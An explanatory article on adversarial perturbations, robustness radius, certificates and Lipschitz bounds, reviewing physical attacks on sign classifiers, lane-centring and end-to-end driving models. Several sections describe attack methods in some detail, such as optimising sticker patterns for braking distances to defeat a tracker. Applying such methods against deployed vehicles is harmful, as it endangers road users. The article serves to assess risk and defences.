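# Adversarial perturbations in safety-critical machine learning, and what the robustness radius epsilon guarantees

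## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what does epsilon measure?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a machine-learning model's input that makes the model's output wrong. An attacker or a tester finds it by search. The best-known examples are changes to photographs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered pictures that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture in their figure "ostrich", although the altered pictures look the same as the originals to a human eye. The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, and the researchers had to magnify it ten times to show it in print.

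Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deep networks now interpret camera images in vehicles and help radiologists read scans. A wrong output in either setting can injure someone, so engineers want to show that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction. Epsilon (ε) is the size they choose as the upper limit on the perturbations against which they require or test robustness. The robustness radius is the distance from a given input to the nearest input on which the model's prediction changes. It is a property of the trained model at that input, so engineers don't choose it. People easily confuse the robustness radius with ε because both are distances in the same units.

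### Inputs as lists of numbers

A classifier is a function from a list of numbers to a list of scores, one score per class. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The classifier takes this list, x, and predicts the class with the highest score. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes softmax, the last step in most networks, which turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to one so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so it doesn't change the prediction. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest, and a perturbation must close it to change the prediction.

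The perturbation, δ, is another list of 3,072 numbers, which the attacker adds to x. If the model misclassifies x + δ, it is an adversarial example. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it predicts the wrong class the attacker chose beforehand.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark for robust image classifiers, requires δ to come from a set of allowed changes, typically chosen so that the correct label stays the same throughout the set. Without this restriction, an attacker could paint an ostrich over the panda in a picture, and "ostrich" would then be the correct answer.

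### The size of a change

A norm is a rule that turns the list δ into a single number for its size. L∞ takes the largest change to any one value. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length: square every change, add the squares, take the root. L1 adds up the changes, ignoring their signs, and L0 counts how many values changed (strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves it the same). L1 and L2 are cases of one formula,

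‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and L∞ is its limit as p grows. The norms disagree strongly about what counts as small. Take two changes to an image of 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Norm | Every value moves by 8/255 | One value moves from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.031 | 1 |
| L2 | 1.74 | 1 |
| L1 | 96.4 | 1 |
| L0 | 3,072 | 1 |

The faint change to the whole image is about 32 times smaller than the change to a single value under L∞, but 96 times larger under L1. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for L0, L2 and L∞, acknowledge that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly and decline to say which is best.

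The ε-ball around x is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x under a stated norm, and a reader can learn very little from ε without knowing that norm. The ball is round under L2 and a box with sides of length 2ε under L∞. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, Croce and colleagues use ε = 8/255 for L∞ and ε = 0.5 for L2. Neither ball contains the other. Changing every colour value by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit, while the L2 limit allows a single colour value to move through half its range, far more than 8/255.

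A value of ε also has to be stated with the scale of the colour values. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values between 0 and 1. On that scale, ε = 8/255, about 0.031, allows each colour value to move by up to 8 of the original steps in either direction, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108.

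Not all researchers write ε this way. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the same limit on CIFAR-10 as ε = 8, counted in steps, but uses ε = 0.3 on the 0–1 scale for MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses ε = 0.007 for a change of one 8-bit step because the network it attacks rescales pixels; on the 0–1 scale, one step is 0.0039. Szegedy and colleagues report a root-mean-square change per pixel, which readers must multiply by 28 to get the L2 length for a 784-pixel MNIST image. The software library *Foolbox* (2017) avoids some of this inconsistency by dividing every value by the range the input allows.

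### Robustness at an input

Brau and colleagues define a classifier f as ε-robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. Even for a small image, there are too many x′ to test them all. At ε = 8/255, each 8-bit colour value can take 17 settings, so the ball around an image with 3,072 colour values contains up to 17^3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits.

*Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints* (2016) defines the robustness radius, which it calls "pointwise robustness", as the smallest ε at which the model stops being ε-robust at an input x. Each input has its own radius, so the same model may have a large radius for one photograph and a radius close to zero for another.

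A certificate is a proved lower bound on the radius at an input. A successful attack gives an upper bound, since the radius cannot be larger than the distance to a known adversarial example. If a proof covers changes up to 3/255 and an attack succeeds at 5/255, the radius lies between those values. However, Brau and colleagues call any ε at which the model is robust "a radius", so what some papers report as a radius may be only a lower bound.

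A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but Brau and colleagues stress that a stable prediction can still be wrong. If a model confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, a certificate at that image guarantees only that the model makes the same mistake throughout the ball.

### A linear example

All this can be worked out by hand for a simple classifier with two classes and one score. To compute the score, the classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products and a constant. It predicts class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. Suppose it takes 3,072 input values, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and an image gets a score of 0.5.

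With ε = 8/255 under L∞, the attacker can lower the score most by decreasing every value whose weight is positive and increasing every value whose weight is negative, each by the full 8/255. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by about 0.96. This takes the score from 0.5 to −0.46, which flips the class.

If the direction of each move is instead chosen by a coin flip, with the size still 8/255, most of the shifts cancel. Their total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0003 × √3,072, or about 0.017. To change the class by chance, the total would have to be almost 29 standard deviations from its mean.

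The sizes of the weights add up to 30.72, so a perturbation of L∞ size ε can shift the score by at most 30.72 × ε. This bound reaches 0.5 at ε = 0.5/30.72 = 0.0163, so the radius is about 4.2/255. The classifier is robust at this image for ε = 4/255 but not for ε = 8/255. Some pixels may already be near 0 or 1 and have little room to move, but that only limits the attacker further, so 4.2/255 remains a valid certificate. Under L2, the radius at the same image is about 0.90.

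The L∞ radius depends heavily on the number of inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. If the weights kept their size and the score stayed at 0.5, the radius would shrink to less than a tenth of one 8-bit step.

In this example, aligned changes have √3,072, or about 55, times the effect of random ones, and the pattern extends beyond linear models. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that if the decision boundary curves little, random noise must be about √d times as large as the distance to the boundary to change the prediction, where d is the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) extends the analysis to other kinds of random noise.

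Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on real networks. For one small network trained on MNIST, adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel produced errors on every image. Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, produced none, and noise of 0.3 produced errors on 5%. A model can therefore pass any number of random-noise tests and still have a very small robustness radius.

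### Where the idea came from

Researchers studied adversarial perturbations in spam filtering before they studied them in photographs. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the idea to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email's words could get it past a linear spam filter while leaving the message readable.

Two groups independently put the attack into its modern form in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked detectors of malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, though the work dates from 2013). They fixed a maximum distance, d_max, which is the same quantity as ε, and searched within it for the version of the file that looked most harmless to the detector. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", chose a wrong class and searched for the smallest change that would produce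 it, which amounts to estimating the robustness radius.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such small changes can fool deep networks because the networks behave largely linearly, whereas many had suspected extreme nonlinearity. Their "linear explanation" uses the arithmetic of the example above. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, an aligned perturbation shifts the score by ε × m × n, which grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ size stays at ε. In their test on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, perturbations with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They added that deep networks consist largely of parts that behave almost linearly, and an attack that treated the whole network as linear fooled those networks too and needed little computation.

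The linear explanation has held up less well for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests it directly on networks made up of linear pieces, where the explanation requires an image and its adversarial version to lie on the same piece, or nearly so. The paper reports many pieces between them, and the directions chosen by an attack that assumes linearity crossed more pieces than random directions did. The attack's success is therefore weak evidence that the network is linear. Researchers are still working on the theory, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

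### From single inputs to accuracy

A robustness radius describes a single input, so to evaluate a model, researchers fix ε and measure accuracy over a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model classifies every point in the ε-ball correctly, so at ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least ε.

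People want to know a model's robust accuracy, but for all but small networks they can usually only find upper and lower bounds on it. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, attacks succeed on 35 of those, and certificates cover 40 of the rest. Its robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, because the other 15 correctly classified images have no known successful attack but haven't been proved robust.

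Stronger attacks lower the upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, even though the model hasn't changed. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against a seven-step attack, and 45.8% when the same attack ran for twenty steps. The one-step result therefore overstates the network's robust accuracy by at least ten points.

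### What the attacker knows

All those attacks were white-box, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts these with black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and may only be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's architecture but not its parameters. The taxonomy also distinguishes evasion attacks, which change the inputs of a finished model and are the subject here, from poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data or with the model itself during training.

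Black-box attackers can train a substitute model, attack it, and try the resulting inputs on the target, because adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another. How well this works depends on the substitute. Mądry and colleagues ran the seven-step attack on a separately trained copy of their robust network, and the resulting examples reduced the original's accuracy to 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for the white-box attack. Examples made using a copy that had only ordinary training left the original's accuracy at 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on unperturbed inputs.

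Robust accuracy measured with attacks is hard to interpret without knowing what access the attacks had. A certificate doesn't depend on that access, because ε-robustness is defined over all inputs in the ball. It covers any change within the ball, whether the change comes from an expert with the network's parameters or from a dirty lens.

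## When can an attack on a model cause physical harm?

An adversarial perturbation causes physical harm only if the model makes a wrong prediction, the system takes a wrong action because of it, the action creates a hazard (a state of the system that can lead to harm), and the hazard then results in harm. Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign, and the software in an approaching car labels it as a speed limit sign. If the car acts on that label, it enters the junction without braking, which is a hazard. Harm follows only if someone else is in the junction and nobody manages to avoid the crash.

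An attack that makes a car misread a sign in some camera frames often causes no harm, because the camera delivers a stream of images and the car needs to recognise the sign in only some of them. The car can also check the camera against other sensors or a stored map, and a human driver can see the sign and brake. If the car still plans a dangerous move, a fallback controller that slows it whenever something blocks its path can prevent a crash.

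*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that designers must protect a self-driving car against missed stop signs whether or not anyone attacks it, because detectors miss some ordinary signs and sometimes the sign is gone. For the same reason, it questions whether a stop-sign classifier is better if it resists imperceptible perturbations but makes more mistakes on unaltered signs. This is a good argument against counting every misclassified sign as a crash. It is weaker for an attack that causes the same error in frame after frame, because protection designed for occasional, unrelated misses may fail. Only experiments can show how often an attack leads to a crash.

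### The stop sign with stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A perturbation on a real object has to fool the classifier from many distances and angles, so they photographed the sign under varying conditions, added synthetic changes such as different crops and brightness, and searched for one pattern that worked on average across all the images. A mask confined the pattern to areas where it would pass for graffiti, and a penalty term favoured colours that a printer can reproduce. The stickers are plainly visible, so the altered image lies outside any small ε-ball around the original.

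The attack targeted a small network with 91% accuracy on a set of US road signs. In stationary tests at 15 combinations of distance and angle, from 5 to 40 feet away, the network labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" every time. In smartphone video filmed from a car moving at up to 20 mph, it gave the same wrong label in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Stickers made for a second network, trained mostly on German signs, produced the attacker's chosen label in 87.5% of frames.

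These percentages measure only how often a perturbed input led to a wrong prediction. The researchers had full access to both networks and cropped each image to the sign by hand. They ran the networks on recorded video, so no prediction controlled a car.

A real car first has to use a detector to find the sign in the scene. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the sticker experiments. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that the careful cropping had made the attack look stronger than it was. A detector never draws its box exactly around a sign, so the pattern reaches the classifying stage slightly shifted and rescaled.

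Eykholt and colleagues then tried imprecise crops. The share of images given the attacker's chosen label fell to 70% on one network and 60% on the other, but 90% and 100% of the images, respectively, still got some wrong label. They also reported that an improved version of the attack worked on detectors, so the protection Lu and colleagues had found held for the particular signs they tested but not against the improved attack.

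### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Altered speed limit signs, printed without access to the car's model, consistently fooled the car in real driving conditions. This result on one car doesn't show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks that hide a sign from the detector. They used four recent car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they designed the stickers to fool two public detectors and hoped the attacks would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack,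 public detector, car and sign. The team tried each combination three times.

Two of the 30 combinations hid the stop sign in all three runs, both from the same car. The other 28 never worked, although the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between research models. So a method from the research literature can reliably defeat a product on the market, but an attacker can't count on it working on another car.

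Wang and colleagues think that a feature they call spatial memorization makes it harder to hide a traffic sign from a car. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the sign at the right moment. Because these cars remember a sign after detecting it once, an attack that hides a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. When the researchers rescored earlier hiding attacks to account for this memory, some success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even for attackers with full access to the model.

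Memory can't explain all of the failures on real cars, though. All six versions of the stop-sign attack failed on the one car without memory, while the car on which two versions worked had it. Poor transfer from the public detectors is a more likely explanation for the stop-sign results.

The test conditions also matter. The researchers drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons. A camera records many more frames per metre at that speed than at normal driving speeds, so the car has more chances to detect the sign, which may make hiding it harder. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023, but that figure counts all sales of the brands involved, and they tested only one model from each brand. They judged success by whether the stop sign appeared on the car's display, but a driver who looked at the road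 would still have seen the sign.

### From missed frames to a missed stop

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, traced the effects of an attack further, from the detector to the car's control software. They printed attacked stop signs at full size, set them up beside a real road, filmed them from 4 to 45 metres away, and measured how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then ran a simulated car with tracking, planning and control software, and randomly deleted its stop-sign detections to match the measured rates.

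The attacks hid the sign from the detector in up to 71% of all frames. The simulated car still stopped every time, at 25, 30 and 35 mph, under all five combinations of attack and detector.

The attacks hid the sign at distances that did not affect whether the car stopped in time. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop, so it must detect the sign before it gets that close. One attack hid the sign well from far away, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector still found it in 90% of frames, so the tracking software had registered the sign by the time the car had to brake.

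Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks. They optimised the patterns only for distances that affect braking, and weighted each size of the sign in the image by how often a moving car's camera records it. This raised the violation rate by about 70 percentage points on average, counting only settings in which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign. One redesigned attack made the car run the sign in 40% of trials at 25 mph and in all trials at 30 mph.

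The change was so abrupt because the tracker drops a sign only after consecutive misses, six in a row with one of the study's settings. At 15 to 20 metres, the original attack hid the sign in 12.7% of frames and the redesigned version in 94.0%. If misses are independent, the probability of six in a row is 0.127⁶, or about four in a million, for the original and 0.94⁶, or 69%, for the redesigned version. The share of misclassified frames is therefore a poor guide to what the car will do. An attack can have a high share and no effect on the car, and a moderate improvement at the right distance can defeat the tracker.

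The simulation also deletes detections at random, so its misses are independent. On a real road, the same glare or viewing angle lasts for many frames, so misses probably cluster. Clustered misses produce longer gaps between detections, so the simulated tracker may look safer than a real one.

How hard the car brakes also affects the outcome. In one setting, an original attack caused violations in 20% of runs when the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared, and in none when it braked at 6.0. The redesigned attack caused violations in every run at both rates.

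The simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs when the pedestrian wore a T-shirt printed with a pattern from earlier research that hides its wearer from a detector. The redesigned pattern raised this to about 82%. The claim that the rest of the car compensates for perception errors therefore held for the stop-sign attacks of the time but not for the attack on pedestrian detection.

### Attacks on steering and on whole routes

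A driver has several seconds to notice a missed sign, but may not have that long to notice an attack on steering. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020) describes road-surface patches that mislead automated lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane. The target was OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can install in more than 80 car models. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), which summarizes this line of research, notes that such patches can push a car out of its lane within a driver's reaction time, too quickly for a supervising human to be an effective check.

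Better planning software can prevent a hazard even when an attack still affects the perception model. In *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021), a road patch moved a simulated car running OpenPilot sideways by 0.8 to 1.2 metres, enough to leave the lane. With a planner that accounted for uncertainty in the lane predictions, the car deviated by 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane.

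Some newer driving systems use an end-to-end model, which turns sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking commands. This leaves fewer separate stages in which an error can be filtered out. *Off the Rails* (2026) tests four such models on recorded drives with an adversarial patch in the scene. On one drive, the patch raised the collision rate from 16.7% to 33.3% for two of the models and from 8.3% to 25.0% for a third. These rates are all multiples of one twelfth, so they may rest on as few as a dozen scenes. A patch with a random texture left all four models' collision rates unchanged, so it is unlikely that just any odd object in view would have raised them. Over the full set of drives, one model's rate of unsafe times to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

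*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks on two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, as they drive a 1,130-metre route in the CARLA simulator. Each action affects the model's next input, unlike in tests on recorded data. The attacker can't query the models or see their parameters. One of the attacks adds faint ghost objects to the camera images and keeps every change within an L∞ limit of 4 or 8, presumably on the 0–255 pixel scale, so its perturbations lie in the kind of ε-ball that robustness research uses.

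The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, or 0.7 for running a red light. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100. With a limit of 8, its score fell to 5.4 when the attack altered every frame, and to 60 when it altered one frame in eleven, or about two per second. A score of 60 on a completed route corresponds to one collision with another vehicle. Neither the repeated frames nor the other sensors, which the attack left untouched, gave this model much protection.

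The scores are erratic, however. With a limit of 4, attacking every fourth frame left Transfuser with a lower score (1.1) than attacking every frame (23.4). Interfuser scored higher under some attacks than with no attack. All the results come from one route, so the exact scores are weak evidence, and much of the difference between neighbouring settings is probably due to chance.

Interfuser includes a controller that applies safety constraints to its actions, and Sahu and colleagues credit this controller for Interfuser's smaller losses under attack. Even with the controller, Interfuser's worst score under the ghost-object attack was 35, which corresponds to hitting one pedestrian and running one red light. The controller also made Interfuser stop unnecessarily so often, even with no attack, that it ran out of time after 74% of the route.

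The researchers propose detecting attacks and switching to a safe mode such as parking. Their detector identified every attacked image in the test set, but they had trained it on the same three kinds of attack, and they assume the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

An attack can also cause harm without a collision. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attack in which a car drives in front of a self-driving car and displays patches that steer the victim's car along a route the attacker chose. In simulation, the victim's car ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, with both cars obeying the traffic rules. A fallback that reacts to imminent collisions would not have been triggered. The researchers also tried the attack on a small physical robot car.

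The studies differ in how much of the set-up was real:

| Study | Perturbation | Target | Furthest link shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | Physical stickers | Research classifiers, on recorded video | Wrong prediction |
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | Physical signs | A commercial car | Wrong prediction |
| Wang and colleagues, production cars | Physical stickers | Four cars on the market | Sign missing from the display |
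| Wang and colleagues, stop-sign simulation | Physical signs, filmed | Simulated car | Missed stop |
| *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* | Simulated road patch | OpenPilot in a simulator | Departure from the lane |
| *Off the Rails* | Patch in recorded scenes | Research planners | Collisions, as computed from planned paths |
| Sahu and colleagues | Digital changes to camera images | Research models in a simulator | Simulated collisions |
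| *Beyond Crash* | Patch on another car | Simulated car and small robot car | Arrival at the attacker's destination |

The tests on production cars produced only wrong predictions or missing displays, and the collisions were all simulated or hypothetical. These staged experiments show what an attacker could achieve but don't measure how often anyone tries. Tracing a real accident to an attack would be difficult because an investigator would need the camera frames and the exact version of the model, and would have to show that the model handles the same scene correctly without the perturbation. A digital change may also leave no trace, unlike stickers, which remain on the sign after a crash.

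### How the chain differs in medicine

A diagnostic model often works on a single scan, so there may be no other frames to correct a wrong prediction. The perturbation also doesn't have to remain effective after printing, at a distance or in bad weather. An attacker who can alter the stored file can change each value by an exact amount, which makes a small digital perturbation a more realistic threat here than on a road. But the same attacker could also swap two patients' scans or edit the report, so protecting the file may do more good than making the model robust.

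The main safeguard against a wrong prediction about a medical scan is the radiologist. A perturbation that a human can't see leaves the scan as readable as before, so a radiologist who examines it independently can overrule the model. This safeguard is weaker if the radiologist looks only at scans the model has flagged, because the radiologist may then never see a tumour that the model misses. Whether a wrong prediction is dangerous can therefore depend on how the hospital uses the model.

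### Safety or security?

Safety engineering deals mainly with harm from faults and accidents, and security engineering with harm that people intend. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022) conclude that adversarial robustness is "mainly a security concern" from the standpoint of machinery safety. European law requires a risk assessment for machinery, and risk combines the probability of a hazardous event with its severity. Tests with random corruptions of the input can help to estimate the probability of failure, whereas a search for the worst possible input can show only that a failure exists, not how often it will occur.

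Brau and colleagues use the word "attack" but point out that their analysis does not require intent. They treat an adversarial perturbation as the worst case of a noisy input, though they also say that such perturbations rarely occur by chance unless they are large. The two groups therefore agree on much of the substance, but how often small adversarial perturbations occur by chance remains an open question.

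Sutton, Zhou and colleagues measured this in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2024). They trained networks to tell pairs of classes apart, attacked each image, and recorded the L2 length of the smallest successful perturbation they found. For each image they could attack, they drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball with a radius 2, 5 or 10 times that length. They also tested two ready-made networks on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. The last three columns of the table give the share of attackable test images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations caused an error.

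| Test images | Attackable | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.6% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

Most of the images were vulnerable to attack, but random noise twice the length of the attack almost never caused an error, even with 2,000 attempts per image. The chance that any single random perturbation causes an error is even lower. Sutton's (2024) talk on the same work, *Can we certify adversarial robustness for classifiers learning high dimensional data?*, gave the example of a cat picture on which 83 of 2,000 random perturbations caused an error. Those perturbations changed pixels by up to 1.6 on the 0–1 scale.

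Sutton and colleagues also work out how unlikely such an error is when the boundary between two classes is flat near an image and lies at distance r. A random perturbation from a ball of radius k × r causes an error only if it lands in the cap of the ball beyond the boundary. That cap fits inside half of a smaller ball with radius r × √(k² − 1), so with n input values the probability of landing in it is at most

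½ × (1 − 1/k²)^(n/2).

This shrinks exponentially as n grows. For a CIFAR-10 image, where n is 3,072, the probability is below 10⁻²⁷ at k = 5 and at most about one in ten million at k = 10.

Measured error rates are far higher than the formula predicts. At k = 10, it implies that 2,000 attempts would cause an error on at most about 0.02% of images, but Sutton and colleagues found errors on 40.6%. Either the boundaries of real networks are far from flat, or the attacks missed much smaller perturbations, so the noise was really more than ten times the robustness radius. Assuming a flat boundary would therefore badly underestimate the danger from strong noise.

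For small perturbations, these results support Siedel and colleagues. An accidental change of the same size as an adversarial one will almost never have the same effect, at least if it resembles random noise. The ineffective random-texture patch in *Off the Rails* also supports this. A very small probability per image can still matter for a camera that records millions of frames, but engineers can estimate that probability with noise tests, without searching for the worst case.

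But real disturbances often differ from random noise, because rain, glare, dirt and blur change neighbouring pixels together. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* cites an experiment in which moving one object around in the background at random sometimes made a detector miss other objects. Sahu and colleagues also simulated an attack that uses sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The attack blurs the image without searching for a harmful pattern, and blurring every frame cut Transfuser's score from 100 to 0.13. A loose mounting could also blur a camera's images. Blur that strong changes the image greatly and visibly, so robustness within a small ε-ball would not guard against it.

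Siedel and colleagues note that training against either random corruptions or adversarial perturbations gives only limited or selective protection against the other. When Sutton and colleagues added strong random noise to the training images, the networks remained about as easy to attack and became much less accurate. A manufacturer that wants protection from both dirt and attackers therefore has to test for each separately.

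Whether a safety assessment needs to cover attackers depends on who can reach the model's input. If a machine stands in a locked hall and no outsider can touch its camera, its data or the objects in front of it, tests with dirt, blur and poor light are more relevant to the risk than a search for the worst-case perturbation. A car on a public road has no such barrier, since anyone can put a sticker on a sign. A safety assessment that leaves attackers to the security department would miss a way people can get hurt.

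## How does a bound on the input change bound the change in the prediction?

Nobody can test every input in an ε-ball, so a proof of robustness needs a limit on how fast the model's scores can change. The Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a function can amplify a change in its input, provides this limit. If the input changes by at most ε, the scores change by at most Lε.

For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of ±0.01, L is 30.72 under L∞ (the sum of the weights' absolute values) and about 0.55 under L2 (the Euclidean length of the list of weights). Dividing the score of 0.5 by each constant gives a radius of 0.0163 under L∞ and 0.90 under L2. The same reasoning works for a deep network, but L is much harder to find.

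### From a margin to a radius

With several classes, the leading score can fall while a rival's score rises. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, prove how much of this a given margin can absorb under L2. Suppose a perturbation δ lowers the leading score by a and raises a rival's score by b. The list of scores as a whole moves by at most L‖δ‖₂, so a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖₂)². The gap between the two scores shrinks by a + b. This sum is largest when a and b are equal, where it comes to √2 × L‖δ‖₂. The prediction therefore can't change while

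‖δ‖₂ < margin / (L√2).

Every other class starts at least one full margin behind the leader, so the same bound covers all of them.

Suppose the two highest scores before softmax are 7 and 4, and L is 10. The certified radius is 3/(10 × √2), or about 0.21. A perturbation of length 0.1 moves the score vector a distance of at most 1, so in the worst case the higher score falls to 6.29 and the other rises to 4.71.

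Brau and colleagues give the general formula for an Lp norm, which replaces √2 with 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. For L∞ the factor is 2, because the top class's score can fall by the full Lε while another class's score rises by the full Lε. L must also be the constant for the norm being used.

A large margin does not by itself guarantee a large radius. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 100 also multiplies the margin and L by 100, so the radius stays the same. In an example from Brau and colleagues, ResNet-56, an image-recognition network with 56 layers, has a margin of 10.2 at one CIFAR-10 image but loses all of it within an L2 distance of about 0.07. A perturbation of that length could change about 320 of the image's 3,072 colour values by one 8-bit step each.

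The other network is 1-Lipschitz (L is at most 1), so its margin can fall by at most √2 per unit of distance. Its certified radius at the image is about 0.24, so its margin there is 0.34. That is a thirtieth of the first network's margin, but this network keeps its prediction over more than three times the distance.

### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

Every feed-forward network made of standard layers other than attention has a finite Lipschitz constant, but ordinary training leaves its value unknown. The easiest way to bound it is to multiply the constants of the layers. If one layer at most doubles a difference and the next at most triples it, together they amplify it at most sixfold. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the L2 constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. ReLU, an activation function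 that replaces negative values with zero, has a constant of 1. Where a network adds the outputs of two branches, the sum of their constants bounds the constant of the result.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is always a valid bound, but it is usually far too high. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of over a million. A network can reach its bound only if the direction each layer stretches most is mapped to the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1, but the product of their separate constants is 4.

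Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how much this loosens the bound on a small network for 28-by-28-pixel images. With ordinary training, the product of the layer constants was about 40 times the largest slope they could find in the network. Other sources of looseness, including the use of one constant for every image, added a factor of about two. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation found by an attack was 0.97. A radius of 0.012 covers little more than a change of one 8-bit step in each of nine pixels.

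### Building a network with a known constant

Designers can avoid most of this waste by using orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. An orthogonal layer has a constant of exactly 1, and so does any chain of such layers, so multiplying the layers' constants gives the chain's exact constant. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value would also bring its constant to 1, but the matrix would then shrink differences in every direction it had stretched less than the maximum. Over many layers, the differences between images would shrink, and so would the margins.

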